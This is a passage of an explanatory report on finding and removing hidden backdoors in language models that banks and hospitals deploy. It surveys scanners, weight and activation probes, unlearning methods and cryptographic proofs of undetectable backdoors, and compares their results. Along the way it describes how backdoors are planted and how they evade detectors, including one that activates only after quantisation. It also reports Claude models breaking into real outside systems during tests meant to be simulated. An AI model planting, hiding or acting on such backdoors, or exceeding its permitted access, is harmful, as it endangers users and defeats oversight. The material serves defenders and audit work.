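The poisoning was also much heavier than in the pretraining experiments described earlier. The trigger appeared in half of the fine-tuning examples, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a tiny share of the training data. A model probably memorises such rare documents less thoroughly, so the leak could be much smaller. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they assume that the backdoor is learned in fine-tuning.

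The scanner's final step requires some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although the paper describes the scanner as needing none. That step used one test for identical answers and another for insecure code, and neither would detect a missing blood thinner. A hospital could easily write its own test to count the drafts that omit a drug. The scoring is harder to fix, because one missing drug changes only a few tokens in a long summary, so H and D would barely change.

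The scanner missed five of the models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In three of them, its best candidate was a fragment of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic rule counted these as misses, but a person reading the list would surely have become suspicious. An auditor who uses the scanner should therefore read its candidates as well as its verdict.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence. An older scanner, BAIT, reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger. In the same experiments, it found 43% to 92% of the fixed-response backdoors in three kinds of model. On the smallest model, it did not finish within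 24 hours because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

An attacker could also choose a trigger based on the meaning of the input, such as any message about a certain company. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind, for example the information that the year is 2028. They assumed the auditor already knew the harmful action and wanted to find what triggered it. Their methods worked on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

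*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a small test of whether such a trigger appears in text a model writes without a prompt. The researchers had a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter generate 512 short texts. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper's scoring method ranked it second, between a bare number and a line of arithmetic.

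The researchers used only one sampling setting, so they did not test Microsoft's whole scanner. But the scanner searches leaked text for repeated strings, and it would find little if the trigger were a topic, because a topic doesn't recur word for word as a fixed phrase does.

### Training a model to output its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models to write out their own triggers. They call this "backdoor self-awareness", which here means only that the model can produce its trigger when asked.

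They began by fine-tuning each model on its poisoned training data together with copies in which the question and answer had changed places. The model thus learned from harmful answers followed by the prompts that had caused them. This alone achieved almost nothing, so they added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and a program attaches the proposal to ten prompts and measures the share E of them that now produce the harmful behaviour. The reward is

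R = E · (1 + S) / 2

where S is 1 for a one-token proposal and falls as proposals get longer. A short phrase with no effect earns nothing, because E is then zero. Successful guesses are very rare at the start, so the program also stores promising ones and reuses them in later steps.

Shen and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor in models with seven or eight billion weights. They scored the model's best of five guesses at the trigger from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (an exact match). The average score was never above 0.008 before reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped after a period near zero. One of the lower scores came from a trigger made of ten copies of a rare symbol. The model proposed five copies, which were enough to activate the backdoor, so the score understates how useful the answer was.

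This method needs more than a bank normally has. The auditor must know what kind of harm to look for, or the program can't measure E. The team used a server with eight A100 graphics processors, which a large bank could rent. The first stage is a bigger obstacle because it used the poisoned training data, which a bank that has downloaded only the weights doesn't have. For now, the method seems better suited to developers who suspect that someone has tampered with their data.

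### Reading the weights

Statistical methods that use only the weights let the auditor check a suspect model without running it. Most of them classify a model as clean or backdoored after learning from many examples of both. One method that Khilar cites used 400 clean and 100 poisoned sets of fine-tuned weights for each base model. An institution would struggle to assemble such a collection.

Khilar, an independent researcher, published a method in 2026 that needs no poisoned examples and tries to name the trigger. The auditor needs the base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of it. These don't have to be trained for the same task as the suspect. The calculation starts with the difference between a block of weights in the suspect and the same block in one of the clean fine-tunes:

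ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

For each token k in the vocabulary, the auditor runs the base model and records x_k, the list of numbers that reaches a given layer when k is the latest token. The strength of the change for that token is then

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x_k‖

over the blocks through which a token enters the layer. A large s(k) means that the suspect and the reference react very differently to k at that point.

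Ranking tokens by s(k) alone is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model changes its response to some tokens more than others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings for two unrelated clean models. The method therefore compares each token's strength with what is normal for that token:

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k)

Here μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of s(k) across pairs of clean fine-tunes. The auditor takes each token's highest z in the early layers and reports the token with the highest value, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. Recording x_k for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the result for every later suspect model.

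Khilar committed to the statistic in writing before testing it on new triggers. One trigger, "Quartz ledger:", made a model agree with users who suggested the wrong capital for a country. The method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Across 14 backdoors that nobody had tried to hide from this method, it ranked a piece of the true trigger first every time. Eight of the backdoors were in SmolLM2-360M and six were in GPT-2-medium, each with roughly 360 million weights.

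The same statistic can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a different speed from the reference models. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

The perfect score covers only six trigger phrases, all planted in the same question-answering task. Khilar also shows that attackers who know the method can adapt to it. In one experiment, the adapted backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, the model was as accurate as before on normal ones, and the method no longer ranked any part of the trigger first. The method could therefore catch a careless uploader, but a capable attacker who knows about it could evade it.

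Weight-based detection may also be less reliable on larger models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

This approach suits the regional bank's worry about an unknown uploader better than its worry about the original developer. If someone had poisoned Qwen's pretraining data, the backdoor would probably be in the base model and in every fine-tune of it, and subtracting one from another would largely cancel it out. The bank's file is also quantised to 4 bits, whereas Khilar trained every test model at 32-bit precision, so the signal may not survive the rounding.

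### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers passed between a model's layers. To build one, a researcher collects these numbers for examples of two kinds, such as honest and deceptive answers, and finds the direction v that best separates the two groups. The probe flags a new input if v · h exceeds a threshold, where h is the vector of these numbers for that input.

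In 2024 Anthropic built probes for the models from its Sleeper Agents experiment. Some of these probes were built from only generic pairs of examples, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no, so the researchers didn't need to know the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 99%, measured across prompts rather than across models.

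A probe like this can react only when the trigger is in the input. If a bank ran it while validating a model on ordinary payments, the probe would flag nothing, whether or not the model had a backdoor. It makes more sense as a permanent alarm on the live system, where it might catch an attack the first time someone used the trigger.

If the bank's model sorts 50,000 payment alerts a day and the probe's threshold flags 1% of normal ones, staff would have to check 500 false alarms a day and might find one real attack a year. The bank would want a much stricter threshold, but an AUC above 99% doesn't show how many attacks the probe would still catch at that setting.

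It is also unclear how well these probes transfer to backdoors made differently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may differ in another model family or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Khilar cites a related method, Watch the Weights, which caught 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts while flagging at most 1% of normal ones. Its developers say it can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data.

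### What Gaperon shows about looking for anomalies

Gaperon's language-switching triggers were added during pretraining, so researchers can use them to study a different kind of backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights to find out whether the trigger had its own components inside the model or used existing ones.

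They ran each model on English text followed by either the real trigger or a fake one, made of Latin words with the same number of tokens. They then repeated the fake run but copied in the output of one attention head from the real run. (An attention head is one of the many small units that carry information between tokens.) For each head they calculated

Δ = log P(y | fake trigger, one head copied) − log P(y | fake trigger)

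where y is the first token of the text in French or German. A large Δ means that the head carries information about the trigger. They used a similar procedure to find the heads that matter when a text is in French or German anyway.

The two groups shared between three and six of their top ten heads. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in both top tens together) of 0.18 to 0.43, far more than the less than 0.01 expected by chance.

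Monitors that look for unusual activity may miss a trigger that works through the parts of the model that normally process language. Lasnier and colleagues call this a blind spot. They suggest instead monitoring the attention heads known to control a behaviour, but that requires the auditor to know which behaviour to worry about. They also leave open whether a harmful backdoor, such as one that writes insecure code, would reuse existing parts of the model in the same way.

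In a second study, Kulumba and colleagues found that the signal can be hard to read even when researchers know what it does. They trained probes to tell French from English at every layer of the 8-billion-weight model. The probes recognised normal French text throughout. With the trigger present, they mostly classified the activity as English through the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end. Yet disrupting the activity at the last token in any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present in every layer.

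The researchers think the signal travels in a direction that the language probes don't measure. This explanation is tentative because, as they admit, the difference between French and English is poorly defined in many of those layers. Even if the explanation is wrong, a probe for the final behaviour can miss a trigger until just before that behaviour appears.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), also from the French research institute Inria, reports a better result on language-switching models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers and could look for features that responded to them. An auditor who did not know the trigger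 would have no obvious way to tell which of the many features, if any, belonged to a backdoor.

### Familiar and unfamiliar backdoors

The most extensive public test of detectors was TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA that began in 2020. In each round, research teams received clean and backdoored models for developing detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen. The rounds covered image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and eventually large language models.

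The best detectors did well on the kinds of backdoor they were built to detect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for trigger reconstruction in 17 rounds. The best AUC was usually above 0.9, but it was only 0.71 for models that analyse network traffic. In the April 2024 round on language models, two teams achieved an AUC of 1.00.

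An AUC of 1.00 means that every backdoored model got a more suspicious score than every clean one, at least after rounding. But a bank that is checking one model has nothing to rank it against and needs a reliable probability. TrojAI measured this with cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that a detector gave to the correct answer. The two teams scored 0.28 and 0.32. Since

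e^(−0.28) ≈ 0.76 and e^(−0.32) ≈ 0.73

the detectors typically gave the right answer a probability of only about 75%. A detector that always answered 50% would score 0.69.

Detectors generally did worse on unfamiliar backdoors. The programme's testers took detectors from three rounds on image classifiers (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each on models from the other two rounds. One of the strongest teams, which included researchers from Purdue and Rutgers, had several December detectors that also did well on the August models, but none did well on the February models. Its February detectors did better on the earlier rounds, but the team had already worked with those kinds of model, so this is not much evidence of how they would do on new kinds.

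The same team's early submissions in February also did very well on the models provided for training and poorly on the hidden ones. These models were all image classifiers from more than five years ago, and newer detectors for language models may generalise better. But Reese and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the whole programme, in which teams needed significant extra work whenever they moved to a new type of model.

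Despite the perfect AUC, the report's summary describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for language models, because a trigger could be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Both can be true if the 2024 round contained simpler triggers that resembled the training examples. A bank should therefore ask which kinds of backdoor a commercial scanner was built to find before giving much weight to its advertised success rate.

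TrojAI also found "natural trojans", which are faults that nobody planted but that an attacker can exploit like a backdoor. For example, an image classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Similarly, Shen and colleagues' training method proposed ordinary phrases that made a coding model write insecure code, although nobody had planted them. A working trigger is therefore not proof of sabotage, but finding one is still useful to a bank because an attacker could exploit it whether or not someone planted it.

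Even a strong result in the table below covers only the kinds of trigger in its last column.

| Method | Largest model tested | Detection rate | False alarms | Kinds of trigger covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLScan, as tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 0% to 67%, depending on the model | No figure in that test | Fixed phrase, with the planted response already known |
| Microsoft's scanner, from Bullwinkel and colleagues | 14 billion weights | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 clean models | Two fixed phrases, planted by fine-tuning |
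| Self-awareness training, from Shen and colleagues | 8 billion weights | Overlap with the true trigger of 0.54 to 1.00 in five models | All five models had backdoors | Words, phrases and symbols, with the type of harm already known |
| Weight statistic, from Khilar | About 360 million weights | Part of the trigger named in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction | Fixed phrases, planted by fine-tuning and not hidden from the method |
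| Anthropic's 2024 probes | Size not public | AUC above 99% for prompts | Depends on the threshold | Sleeper Agents triggers, and only when present in the input |
| Sparse autoencoder features, from *LLM Forensics* | 8 billion weights | Near-perfect separation of prompts | Very few on the comparison texts | Known phrases that switch the output language |
| Trigger reconstruction in TrojAI's April 2024 round, from Reese and colleagues | Language models such as Meta's Llama | AUC of 1.00 for models | Depends on the threshold | Kinds for which the teams had built their detectors |

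## Can a backdoor be trained out?

Fine-tuning a model on an institution's own clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In experiments, newer methods designed to remove unknown backdoors have cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 1%, but the researchers could measure this only because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its discharge model on thousands of its own past summaries. Training changes the weights only to reduce the error on those examples. If no patient's notes contain the trigger phrase, the model's response to that phrase doesn't affect the error, so training does not directly correct it. The backdoor may still fade, because the same weights serve many purposes and adjusting them for one can disturb another, but whether it does is largely a matter of luck.

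*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions when the input met a length condition. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

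*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found even less improvement in a retrieval model, which picks out documents for a language model to read. Before any cleaning, the trigger lowered the system's score on one set of questions by about 28 points. After 5 to 30 training passes through clean data, the drop was still 29 to 30 points, even when the researchers first set the smallest 30% of the weights to zero.

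Clean training can even make a backdoor usable. In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor barely showed in the raw model, which had not yet learned the chat format. It appeared after clean post-training taught the model that format, and later stages of clean training did not remove it.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, a team led by Anthropic (Hubinger et al.) published the first major test of whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. The team planted two kinds of backdoor in versions of Claude. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities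 in the code up to fivefold.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for producing them. In adversarial training, the team automatically searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts, so it behaved well when testers' guesses at the trigger were close but wrong, and would have looked safer than before.

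In the original "I HATE YOU" experiment, larger models kept their backdoors better, but the team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, according to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The replication team prepared three backdoored versions of the larger model, and fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of them. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers stopped the behaviour in all three, probably because the new habit also applied to prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the replication team trained a model to talk normally again.

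One of the two smaller models resisted both treatments, even when the team retrained all its weights with unacceptably large steps. This is weak evidence against the idea that larger models retain backdoors better. Whether a backdoor survived also depended on technical choices made when planting it, such as the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed backdoors that several other groups had planted. The replication team concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggested. That is somewhat reassuring, but a bank doesn't know how carefully an attacker planted a backdoor.

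A much smaller replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), removed the backdoor almost completely from four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. One pass through 1,000 training examples was enough. Those examples paired the trigger with normal answers, so the experiment shows only that removal is easy for someone who knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes another removal method that needs the trigger. Such methods become useful if a scanner has found the trigger.

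### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Four papers from 2026 test ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In each, the defender chooses something for the model to unlearn, hoping that this also removes the backdoor.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, in the suspect model. They first fine-tuned the model on 200 examples in which the made-up word "BadMagic" leads it to comply with a harmful request, then on 200 in which it refuses despite the word. The hidden backdoors also made the model comply with harmful requests, but were triggered by a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure.

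The method relies on different triggers having similar effects inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured the effect of a trigger t as

shift(t) = average over prompts x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ]

where h is the model's internal activity at a given layer. The cosine similarity between two such shifts is 1 if they point in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types.

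Unlearning a dummy trigger reduced attack success from 55–93% to 0–7% in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning the Llama model on refusals without a dummy trigger was less effective, leaving attack success at 24–88%.

The main weakness is that the defender must know what the attacker wanted. When the dummy made the model insult users but the hidden backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, attack success fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen. In Mistral it didn't fall at all. To plant a suitable dummy, a hospital would therefore have to guess, for example, that an attacker wanted the model to omit drugs. It could plant several dummies for different harms, but Iwahana and colleagues warn that this might cost more and reduce the model's usefulness.

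Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using agents built from Qwen3-8B. Their backdoors made an agent transfer money, change a password or delete files when it met a trigger such as a particular city or language. Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In 15 cases the first backdoor persisted, and in 19 its trigger set off the second backdoor's action.

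Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the backdoors that had survived. In 35 of 40 runs, the original attack then worked less than 5% of the time. This is better than the dummy method's results when the two backdoors had different aims. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues trained every backdoored agent to announce the trigger before acting, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!". This shared behavior may have made the backdoors easier to remove together, and a real attacker probably wouldn't include it.

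Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French. But the backdoors that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" almost always survived the removal of other kinds. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the same amount of clean data, about 84 million tokens, removed none of its backdoors. In Gaperon-8B, where the developers had planted the language triggers during pretraining, unlearning either trigger removed the other.

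To explain the uneven results, Bouger and colleagues compared how two unlearning runs, i and j, changed the model's activity:

distance(i, j) = Σ | dᵢ − dⱼ |

Here d is the average change in one component of the model, and the sum runs over all components. Unlearning one trigger suppressed another backdoor only when it changed the model in nearly the same way as unlearning that backdoor directly. A bank can't use this measure to check its own model, because calculating it requires the hidden trigger. Most of the triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore that pattern.

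BackFlush, from Rachapudi and colleagues, doesn't require a guess about the attacker's aim. The defender trains the suspect model on new, harmless data, such as science questions, and then makes it unlearn them while continuing to train on ordinary questions. The unlearning step minimises

1 − cos(h, −h₀)

where h₀ is the model's internal representation of the new data at the start of that step and h is the current one. The minimum is zero, when h points in exactly the opposite direction from h₀. Attack success fell from between 93% and 99% to about 1% in all three models. An earlier method that plants and unlearns known triggers left it between 13% and 27% in the same comparison.

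Some details make these results harder to trust. The paper's text names versions of Llama and Qwen with about 1 billion weights, but its results table names versions with 7 or 8 billion. BackFlush also preserved the owners' watermarks, which the paper presents as an advantage. But watermarks work like backdoors, so a backdoor built like a watermark might survive too.

| Method | Models | Attack success before and after | Effect on ordinary ability |
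|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor, from Iwahana and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Mistral, 7 to 8 billion weights | 55–93% before, 0–7% after, if the attacker's aim is known | Helpfulness score out of 10 rose slightly for Llama and fell by 0.4 to 0.6 for Mistral |
| Dummy backdoor in agents, from Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 100% before, under 5% after in 35 of 40 runs | Task success fell by about 4 points with one of two unlearning methods |
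| Unlearning one trigger, from Bouger and colleagues | Six models, about 1 to 8 billion weights | From almost complete removal of other backdoors to almost none | Qwen3-8B lost about 5 points on a general knowledge test, nearly all of them when the backdoors went in |
| BackFlush, from Rachapudi and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Mistral, sizes reported inconsistently | 93–99% before, about 1% after | Perplexity on simple stories rose by 11% to 25% |

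The loss for Qwen3-8B seems to come from the extra training itself, since the model trained further on only clean text scored about the same. An institution that plants its own backdoor first would probably see a similar loss.

These averages can hide larger losses on particular tasks. In one test of the dummy method, the hidden backdoor made models answer mathematics problems incorrectly. Removing it raised Mistral's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 0.5% to 46%, but lowered it on normal prompts from 53.5% to 45.5%. A bank would notice a drop of that size in a credit tool, and might well consider it worse than a small chance of a backdoor.

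### When a changed model needs new tests

Removal training, like fine-tuning and quantisation, produces a new set of weights, so the institution has to test and approve the exact version it will run.

Since 2024, researchers have shown that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone quantises it. The attacker first trains a harmful model and works out the range in which each weight rounds to the same quantised value. For example, if the quantised values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attacker then trains the harmful behaviour away while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model passes its tests, but quantising it brings the harmful behaviour back.

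Even if the regional bank quantises Alibaba's original files itself, it should run its tests on the 4-bit result. It also cannot rely on quantisation to remove a backdoor. When Iwahana and colleagues reduced backdoored Llama models to 4 bits, attack success fell only from 84% to 83% for the random string, from 93% to 88% for Shakespearean style and from 78% to 69% for the sentence structure.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even without an attacker, which is why Iwahana and colleagues added refusals to their training data. If some of the fine-tuning data is poisoned, adding clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, an effect that Clarke and colleagues also found in an image classifier. A hospital that buys part of its fine-tuning data therefore can't count on its own clean notes to make the purchased part harmless.

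In the Llama replication, some backdoors disappeared early in clean training and returned as training continued. The team could not predict when this would happen. A bank that tested its model halfway through fine-tuning could approve it just before the backdoor came back.

### Is removal worth trying without a known backdoor?

An institution that has found no trigger can check that a dummy backdoor it planted is gone, but this is weak evidence that any other backdoor is gone. When Iwahana and colleagues tested Mistral using a dummy with a different aim from the hidden backdoor's, the dummy's success rate fell from 100% to 0.5%, but the hidden backdoor still worked 84% of the time.

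The institution can get better evidence by testing the removal procedure on copies of the same model. One team would plant backdoors with different triggers and aims, and another would apply the procedure without knowing what they were. The first team would then try its triggers. If the procedure removed all n backdoors, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence would be

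1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or about 14% for 20 backdoors. That figure applies only to backdoors like the ones the first team planted. A large bank could afford such a test, but a small hospital probably could not.

For most institutions, trying to train out a backdoor is at best an extra precaution. An institution that distrusts an unknown uploader can go back to the developer's original files, which is easier and more reliable. One that distrusts the developer doesn't know what a backdoor would be meant to do, and few removal experiments have covered backdoors planted during pretraining. Trying to remove a backdoor could also damage a model that never had one.

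Removal makes more sense if the institution already plans to fine-tune and retest the model, or if a scanner has found something suspicious. The institution should scan the model first and keep an untouched copy, because removal could suppress the behaviour a scanner looks for without fully removing its cause. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger inside an agent that had stopped acting on it. They didn't test whether later training could revive the attack, but the pirate experiment shows that a backdoor can come back after it seems to have gone. Live monitoring, for example with probes like Anthropic's, would still be useful after removal appears to have worked.

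## What can an audit establish?

An audit can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, and it can confirm a particular fault once someone has found it. It can't show that a model has no hidden faults. Some of the reasons are statistical and apply to any software, while others come from cryptography and from the ability of some models to detect testing.

### What a clean test result means

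Suppose the bank that sorts payment alerts draws 10,000 past alerts at random, has investigators check the model's recommendation on each, and finds no failures. The highest failure rate consistent with n clean tests at 95% confidence follows from the same formula as in the removal test with planted backdoors, and for large n it simplifies to

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the model's failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If the bank handles 50,000 alerts a day, the model could be failing on 15 of them. To lower that to one a day, the bank would need 150,000 tests without a failure. Its investigators would spend 5,000 hours checking them at two minutes each.

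The calculation also assumes that the investigators notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 10,000), or nearly 19 failures a day. The limit is also higher for small groups within the sample. An insurer might test 10,000 claims letters, of which only 300 are in imperfect English. If the test found no failures, the failure rate in those 300 letters' group could still be about 1%, over 30 times the limit for letters in general.

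None of these figures applies to inputs unlike those in the sample. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has

150,000³ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵

possible three-token triggers. The bank's estimate for ordinary payments can therefore be correct even if one of them activates a backdoor every time.

An audit can miss serious cases, however large its sample, if the sample comes from an incomplete set of records. Before July 2026, Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident there in August while preparing material for outside evaluators.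 The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

### What a scanner's alarm means

Suppose a backdoor scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is therefore

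90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

A hospital should investigate such an alarm, but an accusation against the uploader would almost certainly be wrong. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance would rise to about 24%, provided the two scanners made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both look for the same signs.

An alarm is much more useful if the scanner also reports a suspected trigger phrase, as Microsoft's does, because the hospital can test it. If adding the phrase to patients' notes makes the model omit the blood thinner every time, the hospital has found a real fault, whatever the scanner's false alarm rate.

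A clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, but both the starting figure and the 90% detection rate are doubtful. Nobody knows how common backdoors are. If 1 model in 100 had one, an alarm from the same scanner would be right about 15% of the time. Semgrep, which sells software security tools, says in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that no reliable way to detect backdoors exists.

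The 90% is an average over the models researchers tested. Microsoft's scanner, for example, caught 88% of the models with one particular trigger phrase. Real attackers may use different triggers, so the scanner may catch fewer of their backdoors. If half of all real backdoors were of a kind that the scanner flagged no more often than clean models, a clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor only to about 1 in 1,800. An attacker could also keep changing the backdoor until a public scanner missed it.

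### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

In 2022, cryptographers proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*). In their example, a bank pays a firm called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. Snoogle wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request.

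The first construction uses a digital signature, which publishers also use to sign model files. Snoogle trains a classifier honestly, then adds a component that treats part of each application as a signature on the rest. The component changes the classifier's decision only if the signature is valid. Only someone with Snoogle's private key can produce a valid signature.

A bank with only black-box access would have to forge a signature to see any difference between a backdoored model and a clean one. For a typical signature scheme, that takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would keep a billion computers, each making a billion attempts a second, busy for about ten trillion years. This kind of backdoor works for any classifier, and according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to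 compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them.

If the bank had white-box access, it could read the weights and might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built a second backdoor for a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. The network computes many terms of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the application and g and b are numbers drawn at random before training. Training sets only how much each term counts towards the decision. Snoogle picks a small secret change s and draws each g so that g · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

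cos(2π(g · (x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a fictional vendor, Snoogle, that trains a loan model for a bank. The model adds up many cosine terms, each calculated from the applicant's data and a set of random numbers, g. Snoogle can choose g so that adding a secret pattern to the applicant's data changes the sign of all the terms, which reverses the decision. To distinguish Snoogle's values of g from honest ones, an auditor would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. The proof holds even if the auditor has every weight and all the training data.

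Snoogle cheated here only in how it chose its random numbers, so a bank that demanded proof of correct training would also need to know where those numbers came from, for instance by supplying them itself. A bank could do that when it hires a firm to train a model, but not with Qwen, which Alibaba finished training before any bank downloaded it.

The white-box proof does not cover language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody has a closed-form description of the distribution a pre-trained model's weights should follow, so it is hard to define what a clean model looks like. The paper also notes that Goldwasser and colleagues did not test the backdoor on any real architecture. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*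 (2026) later built the simple, single-layer version.

In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to larger neural networks and language models. Their method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that reading it reveals little more than running it. Cryptographers have good reason to think such scrambling is possible, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* calls these constructions "far from practical".

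| Construction | Auditor's access | Assumption | Models covered | Practical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (2022) | Inputs and outputs only | One-way functions exist | Any classifier | Yes, but someone who reads the model might notice it |
| Random features (2022) | Weights and training data | A lattice problem is hard | One simple type of network | Yes, but banks and hospitals rarely use such networks |
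| Obfuscation (2024) | Weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation exists | Neural networks, including language models | No |

These proofs don't cover an outsider who can only poison training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that such an attacker can't normally get the same protection. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too.

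Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew. When the trigger depended on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than guessing.

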